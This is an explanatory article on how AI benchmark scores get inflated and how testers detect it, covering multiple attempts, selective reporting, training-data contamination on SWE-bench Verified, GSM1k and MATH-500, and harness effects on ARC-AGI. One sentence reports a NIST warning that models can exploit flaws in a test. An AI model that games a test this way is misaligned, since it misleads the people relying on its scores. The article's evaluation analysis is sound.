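The Arena handles this by putting the set-up in a model's listed name. Its coding leaderboard has separate entries for models run through OpenAI's Codex harness, such as "gpt-5.4-high (codex-harness)". Many entries also state how much effort the model was set to use, because a model allowed to reason for longer usually does better and costs more. For example, the Arena added Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 to its image-understanding leaderboard at both "Max" and "xHigh". The company hosting a model can also make a difference. In September 2025 the Arena listed copies of one image generator under separate names because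 they ran on different services.

Giving a model extra attempts at each task raises its score. Suppose a model always solves 300 of a test's 500 tasks, never solves another 100, and has an even chance on each attempt at the last 100. With one attempt per task, it solves 350 on average, or 70%. With three attempts, if the scorer counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, it solves an average of 87.5 of the uncertain tasks and scores 77.5%. The extra 7.5 points are useful to someone who can check the answers and discard the failures, such as a programmer with a good set of software tests, but not to someone who has to rely on the first answer.

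Running a test several times doesn't inflate the score if the tester reports the average. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, lists three runs for Terminal-Bench 4.0 in its *Intelligence Benchmarking* methodology and scores the model on single attempts. The benchmark has only 66 tasks, so each is worth 1.5 points in a single run. If a model had a 50% chance of passing each of 20 tasks, the best of three runs would score about 3 points above the average, and a company could gain those points by publishing its best run without improving the model.

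The scoring rule can also raise a score. On a test of office automation, Artificial Analysis gives a model no credit for a task if it breaks a safety rule, even if it finishes the task. A tester who counted every finished task, regardless of safety violations, would report a higher score for the same behaviour.

NIST, the US standards agency, warns that models themselves can exploit flaws in a test, so a score may not measure what the testers intended.

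### Leaving out bad results

Selective reporting can make chance errors look like progress. Suppose a lab runs 50 benchmarks on a new model that is no better than the old one, and each score has a chance error of about one point. About half of the benchmarks will show a gain. If the lab publishes only the ten largest gains, they will average about two points, and the new model will look like a small but consistent improvement.

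This much luck is not enough to explain a claimed gain of 10 points. Leaving real losses out of the published results can do more harm. If a new model is 10 points better at coding and 10 points worse at writing, a chart of coding benchmarks will be accurate, but a customer who relies on it to choose a model for writing reports will choose the wrong one.

Outside testers can prevent developers from leaving out bad results by running the same tests on every model. The Artificial Analysis index, for example, combines nine tests, with equal weight for office work, coding, science and general questions. Developers can still tune their models to these tests, though five of the nine are at least partly private.

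When only the developer's own figures are available, a reader can compare the announcement with the one for the previous model and ask why any benchmark was dropped. The new model may have done worse on it, but developers also drop tests that have become too easy to separate the leading models.

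## Checking whether the model has already seen the questions

Researchers have several ways to check whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. One method requires the developer's training data, while others require only sending the model text. Each can produce good evidence that a model has seen a question, but none can prove that it hasn't.

### Searching the training data

A match between a benchmark question and the training data proves only that the model had a chance to learn the question. The model may not have memorized it, and even if it did, this may not have raised its score, because it might have solved the question anyway.

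To estimate the effect on scores, researchers can compare a model's scores on questions that have close matches in the training data with its scores on questions that don't. Riddell, Ni and Cohan did this in 2024 for HumanEval and a similar test, MBPP. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that they found a performance gap of 32% to 62.5% between the exercises most and least similar to the training data. Memory may not explain all of that gap. Exercises with many near-copies on the web tend to be standard ones, such as reversing a list, and a model would probably do better on those even if it had never seen the exact wording.

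A search for exact text also misses reworded questions, and only the developer can search most commercial models' data.

### Comparing old questions with new ones

Outsiders can instead compare a model's scores on questions written before and after its training data ended. The model can't have trained on the later questions, so a sharp fall in its score on them suggests that it had seen some of the earlier ones. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, records when each problem appeared so that testers can make this comparison.

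A second model can help rule out the possibility that the newer questions are just harder. Suppose Model A's training data ends in March and Model B's in September. If both models do worse on questions from April onwards, those questions are probably harder. If A's score falls in April but B's doesn't fall until October, leakage is the better explanation, because harder questions would have lowered both scores at the same time.

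This check can miss leakage when new questions closely resemble old ones, as exam questions often do. The published cutoff may also be too early, since developers keep training a model on newer material after pretraining. Even a clear fall in the score doesn't show which questions leaked.

### Asking the model to finish a question

Anyone who can send text to a model can give it the first part of a benchmark question and see whether it writes the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of a question about powers of 2 word for word and answered it correctly, while Llama made up a different question.

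The table shows how often each model completed a question exactly after seeing the first 60% of it.

| Mathematics test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is very hard to explain without memorization, since the missing text usually contains something needed to solve the problem. The zeros on the two newest tests support the same conclusion. Minerva Math, which dates from 2022, shows that a test can be public for years without leaving this kind of trace.

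Some completions are lucky guesses. When Wu and colleagues showed 80% of each question, Llama correctly finished three of the 30 from AIME 2025, a contest held after the model's release. Contest questions often end in stock phrases, so the result for a single question means little. A rate of 54.6% over 500 questions is much stronger evidence of a leak, though the leak may have been accidental. Wu and colleagues point out that GitHub hosts benchmark problems alongside their solutions.

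### What the Qwen result did to claims about reinforcement learning

The finding mattered because many researchers were using Qwen2.5 and MATH-500 to study reinforcement learning. Normally the model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Some studies had found that Qwen's score rose even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers, while Llama gained little or nothing. Taken at face value, this meant a model could get better at mathematics without any information about which answers were right.

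Wu and colleagues reproduced the gain on MATH-500, then repeated the experiment on problems Qwen could not have seen. They used a program to generate long arithmetic expressions from random numbers, with 700 for training and 300 for checking. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards did not reliably improve its performance, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it.

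They also explain how random rewards could bring out memorised answers. The training method discourages any single update from changing a word's probability by more than about a fifth. For a word with a probability of 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and random pushes up and down roughly cancel out. For a word at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which is impossible. Only the lower limit has an effect, and it pushes the probability back up. Words in a memorised answer already have high probabilities, so random rewards make the model more likely to produce them. Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from Qwen getting used to the answer format.

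The arithmetic experiment is less decisive than Wu and colleagues suggest. Evaluating a long expression is different from solving a contest problem, and they had to switch from all-or-nothing rewards to partial credit for close answers. Random rewards might help on contest problems for some reason other than memorization, such as encouraging Qwen to reason in code, as an earlier study proposed. Testing random rewards on newly written contest problems would be a better test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* does show that a claim about reinforcement learning needs more evidence than Qwen2.5's score on MATH-500. The ordinary method, with correct rewards, worked well in the experiment.

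### Asking for facts the question leaves out

A tester can also ask the model for something the question doesn't contain, such as a detail of the official solution. Researchers have done this mostly with SWE-bench Verified, the standard coding benchmark until early 2026.

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023, with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report of a bug or missing feature, along with the project's code from before the repair, and has to change the code to fix the bug or add the feature. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, while others check that everything else still works. The model gets credit only if all the tests pass.

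Many of the original tasks were unclear or had faulty tests, so OpenAI worked with software developers to review 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each one. There were 93 developers, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. The 500 tasks they kept became SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI and Anthropic then reported their models' scores on it in launch announcements. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs that found outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

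Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models only a project's name and a bug report, without the code or a list of files, and asked which file needed changing. The projects had about 760 Python files on average. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file 76% of the time.

There are innocent ways to do this. Some reports mention the file, and a programmer who knows a project well can often guess where a fault lies. Liang and colleagues therefore tried other sets of tasks, and also counted separately the reports that gave no file path or similar clue. These are o3's results:

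| Source of the tasks | All reports | Reports without a file clue |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Rest of the original SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| Newer reports from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

o3 named the right file 17 points less often on newer bug reports than on SWE-bench Verified tasks from the same projects. This is the strongest evidence that it had seen the questions, because general knowledge of those projects should help with both. But prior exposure may not explain the whole drop, since the newer bugs may be in files that didn't exist when o3 was trained, and OpenAI's reviewers had selected the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions. Naming the right file is also only the first step in fixing a bug, so o3's benchmark score wasn't necessarily 17 points too high.

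In a more direct test, Liang and colleagues showed models the lines of code just before each repair. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one passage of the official repair exactly in 31.6% of tasks, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 11.7%. The researchers didn't run this test on newer tasks, so we don't know how many of the matches were short, obvious fixes.

### How many points memory is worth

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated the effect of prior exposure on scores by disguising the projects. They reworded the bug reports, reordered the code within files, rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did, and renamed files and functions. For example, "QuerySet", a well-known name from Django, could become "LedgerSuite". They kept the bug and the tests the same.

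Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points when the tasks were disguised, across four models that included GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The new names lowered scores the most. On tasks written after the models' release, the same disguise didn't lower scores, although the models needed more steps. The disguise therefore doesn't seem to make every repair harder.

This is the best available estimate of how much familiarity raises scores on the benchmark, but it combines two kinds of familiarity. A model that has memorised a repair loses its advantage when the names change, and so does a model that just knows Django well. If the newer tasks came from less famous projects, renaming would have lowered scores on them less, regardless of memorisation. A company whose code has never been public may not need to separate the two, since a model would have neither advantage on that code.

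Chen and colleagues also had experts reveal each bug report bit by bit and note whenever a model supplied details it hadn't yet been given. Every model did this on more than 65% of the tasks, though that figure includes correct guesses about which file was at fault. On more than 18% of the tasks, the models recalled part of the fix or its tests, which is much harder to guess.

### Why a negative result doesn't clear a model

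A model can benefit from a leaked question without being able to recite it. Of the eight models that Liang and colleagues asked to continue the code, o3-mini reproduced the fewest repairs. But it named the right file for 68% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and only 52% of the newer ones, almost the same drop as o3's. Someone who had run only the first check might have concluded that o3-mini had seen few of the questions.

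A model may also refuse to repeat text it remembers, or remember a reworded version that the tester doesn't recognise. Statistical detectors can miss contamination too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that later training can weaken the traces these detectors rely on.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

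OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of these tasks (59.4%) had serious flaws. In 49 of them, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The remaining seven had various other problems.

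The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of tasks contained errors. There may be more, because OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3. For the same reason, the 59.4% figure can't be generalized to the other 362 tasks.

Bad tasks can help reveal leaked answers, because a model is unlikely to pass them without inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. One of them required an "edit_only" parameter that the description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. It could have learned that from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark, but it still had information that the task was supposed to withhold.

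OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the wording of the bug report and the official fix, including the line numbers, when given little more than a task's ID. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word. But OpenAI published selected examples and no overall rate, so we can't tell from them how much each company's score was inflated.

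On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

### What labs report now

Anthropic has continued to publish SWE-bench Verified scores. A June comparison in R&D World (2026), based on the companies' own documents, lists 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. It has no score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

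A score of 95.5% is surprisingly high for a benchmark with so many flawed tasks. Mythos 5 failed only 22 or 23 of the 500 tasks, so even if every failure was on one of the 82 flawed tasks, it passed about 60 of them. Memorization could explain this, but a very capable model might also be good at guessing what a project's programmers would call a new function, or which related bugs they would fix at the same time.

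Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a check for memorisation in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Another Claude model estimated the likelihood that each repair came from memory, looking for signs such as copied code and distinctive comments. According to *Section 6*, a summary of that part of the document, the improvement over earlier models remained no matter how strictly Anthropic filtered out suspicious tasks. This is good evidence that copied repairs didn't produce the improvement. But the filter could miss cases where the model remembered which file to change, or what the hidden tests checked for, and then wrote the repair in its own way. Anthropic left out another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it couldn't resolve its concerns about contamination.

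Warnings about memorisation now appear in the footnotes of launch announcements. Ganhotra found one beside GPT-5.5's score on SWE-bench Pro and another in the Claude Opus 4.7 announcement, which reported that screening had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. These notes help, but a buyer also needs the score without the suspicious tasks. Outsiders can't calculate that score from OpenAI's audits, because the company hasn't published its verdict on each task. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should publish its leakage checks and a second score for any cleaner subset.

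Companies have also turned to tests that they keep private. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It did not give results for rival models or describe how it had checked the tasks. A private test's questions are less likely to leak onto the web, but outsiders cannot run the test or look for faults in it. Scores are somewhat easier to trust when another company made the test. Anthropic's launch page for Claude Fable 5 cites FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports Claude Opus 5's result on a test by Cursor, which makes a code editor.

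### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A developer can have access to a benchmark's questions even if they never appear on the web. Epoch AI, a research group, hired mathematicians to write the difficult problems in FrontierMath. In December 2024 OpenAI used the benchmark to advertise its new model o3. According to Branford and Kraft, it later came out that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation, that the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

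The secrecy was a serious fault, because readers took the score for an independent result. But access to a test does not by itself raise a score. Branford and Kraft, who say that this kind of behaviour invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation, offer no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise.

OpenAI could have kept its promise and still gained an advantage. A developer that has the test problems can choose the version of a model that does best on them, or write practice problems on the same topics. Neither involves training on the test problems themselves, so asking the model to complete a truncated problem would probably not detect either.

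A held-out portion of the benchmark is a better check. If the model does much worse on the hidden problems than on equally difficult ones that the developer could see, access probably helped. But the held-out portion has to be fairly large. With 50 hidden problems and a true success rate of 25%, luck alone would typically move the score by about 6 points, enough to hide a small advantage.

The comparison also becomes less useful as models improve. Once a model solves nearly all of the problems in both groups, its scores on the two can hardly differ.

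## Testing on new questions and on other tests of the same skill

Few benchmarks have a held-out portion, but testers can still check a score in two steps. First, they write new questions with the same topics, format and difficulty as the originals, and run the model on both sets. For chess, a program can generate the new positions. Then they run the model on a different test of the same skill. If the model had memorised the original questions, its score should drop on the new ones. If it had only practised that type of task, it should do well on the new questions but fall behind on the different test.

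At the second step it is better to compare gains than scores, because the different test may be harder. Suppose a company's new model beats its predecessor by 12 points both on a test of school word problems and on new problems of the same kind. On a different test of arithmetic reasoning it gains only 1 point, while rival models with similar gains on the word problems gained 10. Leaked answers can't explain this, since the model gained just as much on the new problems. The company probably trained it heavily on word problems.

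### Writing GSM8K again

The standard example of the first step is GSM1k, a remake of the school-mathematics test GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how the data company Scale AI spent about $180,000 on it. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and, without a chatbot's help, had to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. Another person then solved it without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 survived this check and a further audit. The team dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

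A drop on the new problems is convincing if it is too large to be plausibly due to chance. For example, a model might score 85% on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions and 77% on the 1,205 new ones. The standard error of a score p on n questions is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which gives 0.98 points for the old set and 1.21 for the new one. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 1.56 points, so the 8-point drop is about five standard errors. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a million tries.

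With 100 questions in each set, the standard error of the difference is 5.5 points, so the same drop is about 1.5 standard errors. Luck would produce a gap of that size about one time in seven. A tester needs about 1,200 questions in each set for a smaller drop, from 85% to 82%, to reach two standard errors.

A very large gap can be convincing with far fewer questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a case in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. If the older and recent problems were equally hard and GPT-4 had seen none of them, the chance that all ten successes would be among the older problems would be about one in 185,000.

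### Which models fell on GSM1k

These are some of the GSM1k results. The last column gives the size of the change in standard errors.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 | 4.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 | 0.2 |
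| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | +3.8 | 2.5 |

Of the 63 models in the full results, 17 had scores that fell by more than two standard errors. Chance alone would produce one or two drops that large. The scores of the leading models of the time hardly changed. Even the models with the largest drops could still solve many of the new problems. Math-Shepherd, for example, solved three quarters of the problems it had never seen.

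Individual drops are less certain than they look in the table, because they depend partly on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues used different worked examples and a different answer format, the drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3.

Memorisation explains only part of the drop in scores on new questions. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, on the theory that a model assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd assigned the questions a fairly low probability and still had one of the largest drops. The Llemma models had almost no drop, although their training data included a few GSM8K questions. A developer can cause a drop even if none of the benchmark's questions leaked into the training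 data, by collecting training data that closely resembles the benchmark or by keeping whichever version of the model scores best on it.

The absence of a drop also doesn't prove that a model's training data was clean. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and it would be odd if the company had filtered the data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new school problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. By mid-2024, top models' reported scores on GSM8K were already over 95%, so a remake today would reveal very little about a leading model.

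### Checking that the new questions aren't harder

A drop in score on new questions is weak evidence that the old score was inflated if the new questions are harder. One way to check is to test models older than the original benchmark, since they can't have trained on it. If such a model scores 60% on the old questions and 55% on the new ones, the new set is probably a few points harder. When a recent model falls from 85% to 77%, the added difficulty may then explain about 5 of the 8 points, leaving only about 3 unexplained. This correction is rough because the same increase in difficulty lowers the scores of weak and strong models by different amounts.

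For GSM1k this control was close to useless. Few models had been trained only on data from before 2021, and those few could solve almost none of the problems. The largest version of GPT-2 scored 0.9% on the old set and 0.7% on the new, or about 12 questions and 8. Its score could hardly have fallen, even if the new problems were much harder.

The other checks were better. In 15 minutes, fourteen people who hadn't helped to write the problems solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The most convincing evidence comes from the other models in the study. Claude 3 Sonnet, a middling performer in that set-up, scored 71.9% on GSM8K and 73.5% on GSM1k. If the new problems had been much harder, its score should have fallen too.

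An earlier remake had a very different result. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had been competing on for almost a decade. They took new images from the original sources and repeated the original labelling process. Every model did worse on the new sets, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

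Years of tuning to the old pictures don't seem to explain the drop, because the newest models, which came after the most tuning, tended to lose less than older ones. On ImageNet, the top model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, while the much older AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The rankings barely changed. A one-point lead on the old pictures typically became a lead of 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, the models' scores returned almost exactly to their original levels.

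So a drop is more likely to come from the questions if every model shares it, and from how developers trained the models if only some do. This rule is less reliable for language models than it was for ImageNet. Most developers train on text from the same web, so one leaked benchmark could raise all their scores without changing the ranking.

### Other jobs in the same software project

For coding, the second step can test the model on a different job in a project it has practised on. *Don’t Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* did this with Django, which supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers took a 2022 copy of Django and set three jobs, each with 359 test items. A model had to write a missing method (a named block of code) from its description, finish a half-written method, or repair a broken one using an error report. They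 checked the results with Django's own tests.

They gave these jobs to seven public models that other teams had trained on recorded attempts at SWE-bench-style tasks, and to the same models without that training. Two of the seven sometimes didn't follow the instructions on how to answer, so their large losses may have little to do with coding. The average changes for the other five are as follows.

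| Test | Average change in points |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | +25.6 |
| Writing a Django method | +2.6 |
| Finishing a Django method | −3.7 |
| Repairing a Django method | −3.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.2 |

A change of a few points in one model could easily be luck. But a 25-point gain in repairing software, much of it Django, came with no consistent gain in other Django work.

The researchers also trained two models on the Django jobs themselves. Training the smaller one on repair raised its repair score from 17.8% to 41.0% and changed its other scores by less than 3 points. Training the larger one to finish methods raised its score on that job by 14.5 points but cut its repair score by 22.8 points.

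The SWE-bench result has a more charitable reading. On SWE-bench, a model works through a harness, searching a whole project and editing files over many steps, while the Django tasks supply the right file and require one answer. The training may have taught the models to find their way around a project, a useful skill that the Django tasks don't measure. Django's code is also public, so the models may have already memorized some of it, leaving less room for improvement. The models were also small, with 7 to 32 billion weights, so the result is mainly a reason to distrust a small model advertised on its SWE-bench score alone.

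Models can also rank differently from one test to another without this extra training. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scores 23.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while its older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scores 7.0%. But the older model scores higher at completing Django methods, with 60.2% against 43.5%.

### SWE-bench Pro's public and private code

A benchmark can have a comparison set from the beginning. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe a harder successor to SWE-bench with 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files. The tasks come in three sets:

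- 731 public tasks from 11 open-source projects.
- 858 held-out tasks from 12 other open-source projects.
- 276 commercial tasks from the private code of 18 startups.

For the public set, the team chose projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. The team expects this to discourage AI companies from training on the projects, but the deterrent is only legal, since the code is still on the web. The startups' code is much less likely to end up in training data.

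In Scale AI's launch results from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the commercial ones, while GPT-5 fell from 23.1% to 14.9%. By the formula used for GSM1k, those falls are about 1.8 and 3.1 standard errors, so chance could explain Claude's fall but is unlikely to explain GPT-5's. Leakage might explain GPT-5's fall, but so might stranger or messier code at the startups, since the two sets come from different kinds of project. The held-out set would make a fairer comparison because it mirrors the public one. Deng and colleagues reserved it to check later whether models had been overfitted to the public tasks, and reported no scores on it.

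A later version of the paper appears to show a much larger gap, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7% on the public tasks and 9.1% on the commercial ones. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in how the tests were run. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page lists the same public score, with a limit of 250 turns and no cap on cost. The paper mentions a limit of 50 turns, and the commercial scores appear to come from the older runs with tighter limits. GPT-5's public score rose from about 23% to 41.8%, while its commercial score stayed around 15%.

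Comparing the top scores is no better, because they can come from different models. In June 2026 the comparison site Wombatech listed best scores of 47.1% on the commercial set, by Claude Opus 4.6, and 59.1% on the public set, by GPT-5.4. Developers' own figures are higher still. Morph (2026), which sells coding tools, lists a developer-reported 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, while the best score on Scale AI's standard set-up is 61.5%. Using SWE-bench Pro to check for leakage requires one model's scores on two of its sets under the same limits.

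### Asking maintainers instead of running tests

A tester can also keep the same tasks and change how the answers are judged. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, hired four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches (sets of code changes) for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks from three projects. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

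Maintainers are stricter than automatic tests and less consistent. METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and the reviewers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore counted 68% approval as a score of 100%, so a model whose patches were approved on 34% of tasks would score 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores were still 24 points below the automatic ones on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. Some were just badly written, while others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the bug.

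This gap means that a SWE-bench score greatly overstates how well a model does in practice, but it isn't evidence of gaming. Automatic tests check less than a reviewer does, so the same gap could appear for a model that nobody had tuned. A gap that widened as companies concentrated on the benchmark would be more suspicious. METR found that the adjusted maintainers' scores rose by 9.6 points a year less than the automatic ones, but with a standard error of 5.5. When it counted only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of widening.

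Unlike human contributors, the models also had just one attempt and no comments to respond to. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be larger or smaller now.

### ARC-AGI from version 1 to version 3

The ARC-AGI tests, devised by the researcher François Chollet, use hidden tasks for scoring and change the type of task from time to time. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Public puzzles are available for practice.

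OpenAI's o3 made the first version of ARC-AGI famous in December 2024. An early o3 model scored 75% at $200 a puzzle and 88% at over $1,000, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). OpenAI had trained it on about three quarters of the public training puzzles, which the rules allowed, and the scored puzzles were still new to it. But nobody had tested the same model without that training, so we don't know how many points the training added.

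Scores collapsed with each new version of ARC-AGI and then recovered. Leading models fell back to single figures on ARC-AGI-2 in the spring of 2025. By December, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, had measured 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the grid puzzles with small games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

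These falls show that a high score on one kind of unfamiliar puzzle was a poor guide to the next kind. They don't show that models had memorised the earlier puzzles, since the designers build each version to be hard for the models of the day and intend the first scores to be low.

Models also seem to have become familiar with ARC itself. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns of "new forms of benchmark contamination". In one example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received only numbers, but its written reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the usual ARC colours. The puzzles were therefore no longer an unfamiliar kind of problem, though the model could have picked up the colours from any public ARC puzzle and need not have seen the hidden ones.

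The results of the 2026 competition, announced on 4 December, are better evidence of how much specialised work can raise a score. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's system solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from a winning score of 24.03% the year before. The system ran offline and the test puzzles were hidden, so leaked answers probably don't explain the result. A model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is close to Claude Opus 4.5's score a year earlier, though not necessarily on the same puzzles. A model that small can't do most of what people use Claude for, so a good ARC-AGI-2 score is possible with very little general ability.

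General-purpose models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to nearly full marks in about six months. The table shows recent scores under two harnesses. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
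| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | not given |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the rest come from Faisal. OpenAI had pointed out the effect in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in the official set-up, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

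Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objected to the 99.9% headline. The objection is right that a score with the adapter shouldn't be compared with a rival's standard score, but the title overstates the adapter's role. The adapter lets a model remember what it has worked out but doesn't solve games for it. Even in the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, a few months after GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43%. With the adapter, Astra also needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

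Because the games are hidden, memorised solutions are unlikely to have caused that rise. Training on similar games could still explain it, and OpenAI's July article shows that the company was paying attention to this benchmark. ARC Prize calls the result a step change in ability, but notes that the games are narrow, follow fixed rules and have definite goals. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, should help to separate the two explanations because it will require models to come up with new ideas.

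### Private tests and public scrutiny

OpenAI examined SWE-bench Pro's public tasks and estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The other 1,134 tasks are kept secret to protect them from leaks, so nobody outside Scale AI can check them. If they were equally faulty, about 340 would be broken. Constantin reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the GPT-6 Astra launch. Outsiders can't check the new figures because they can't rerun the hidden games.

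A private test also requires trust in whoever runs it. Truong and colleagues point out that a company may run a benchmark while selling services to the developers it ranks, which gives it a reason to favour its customers. Secrecy is also harder to maintain for AI tests than for school exams, where a pupil remembers a few questions at most. To test a commercial model, the tester normally has to send every question to the developer's computers, where the developer could record it.

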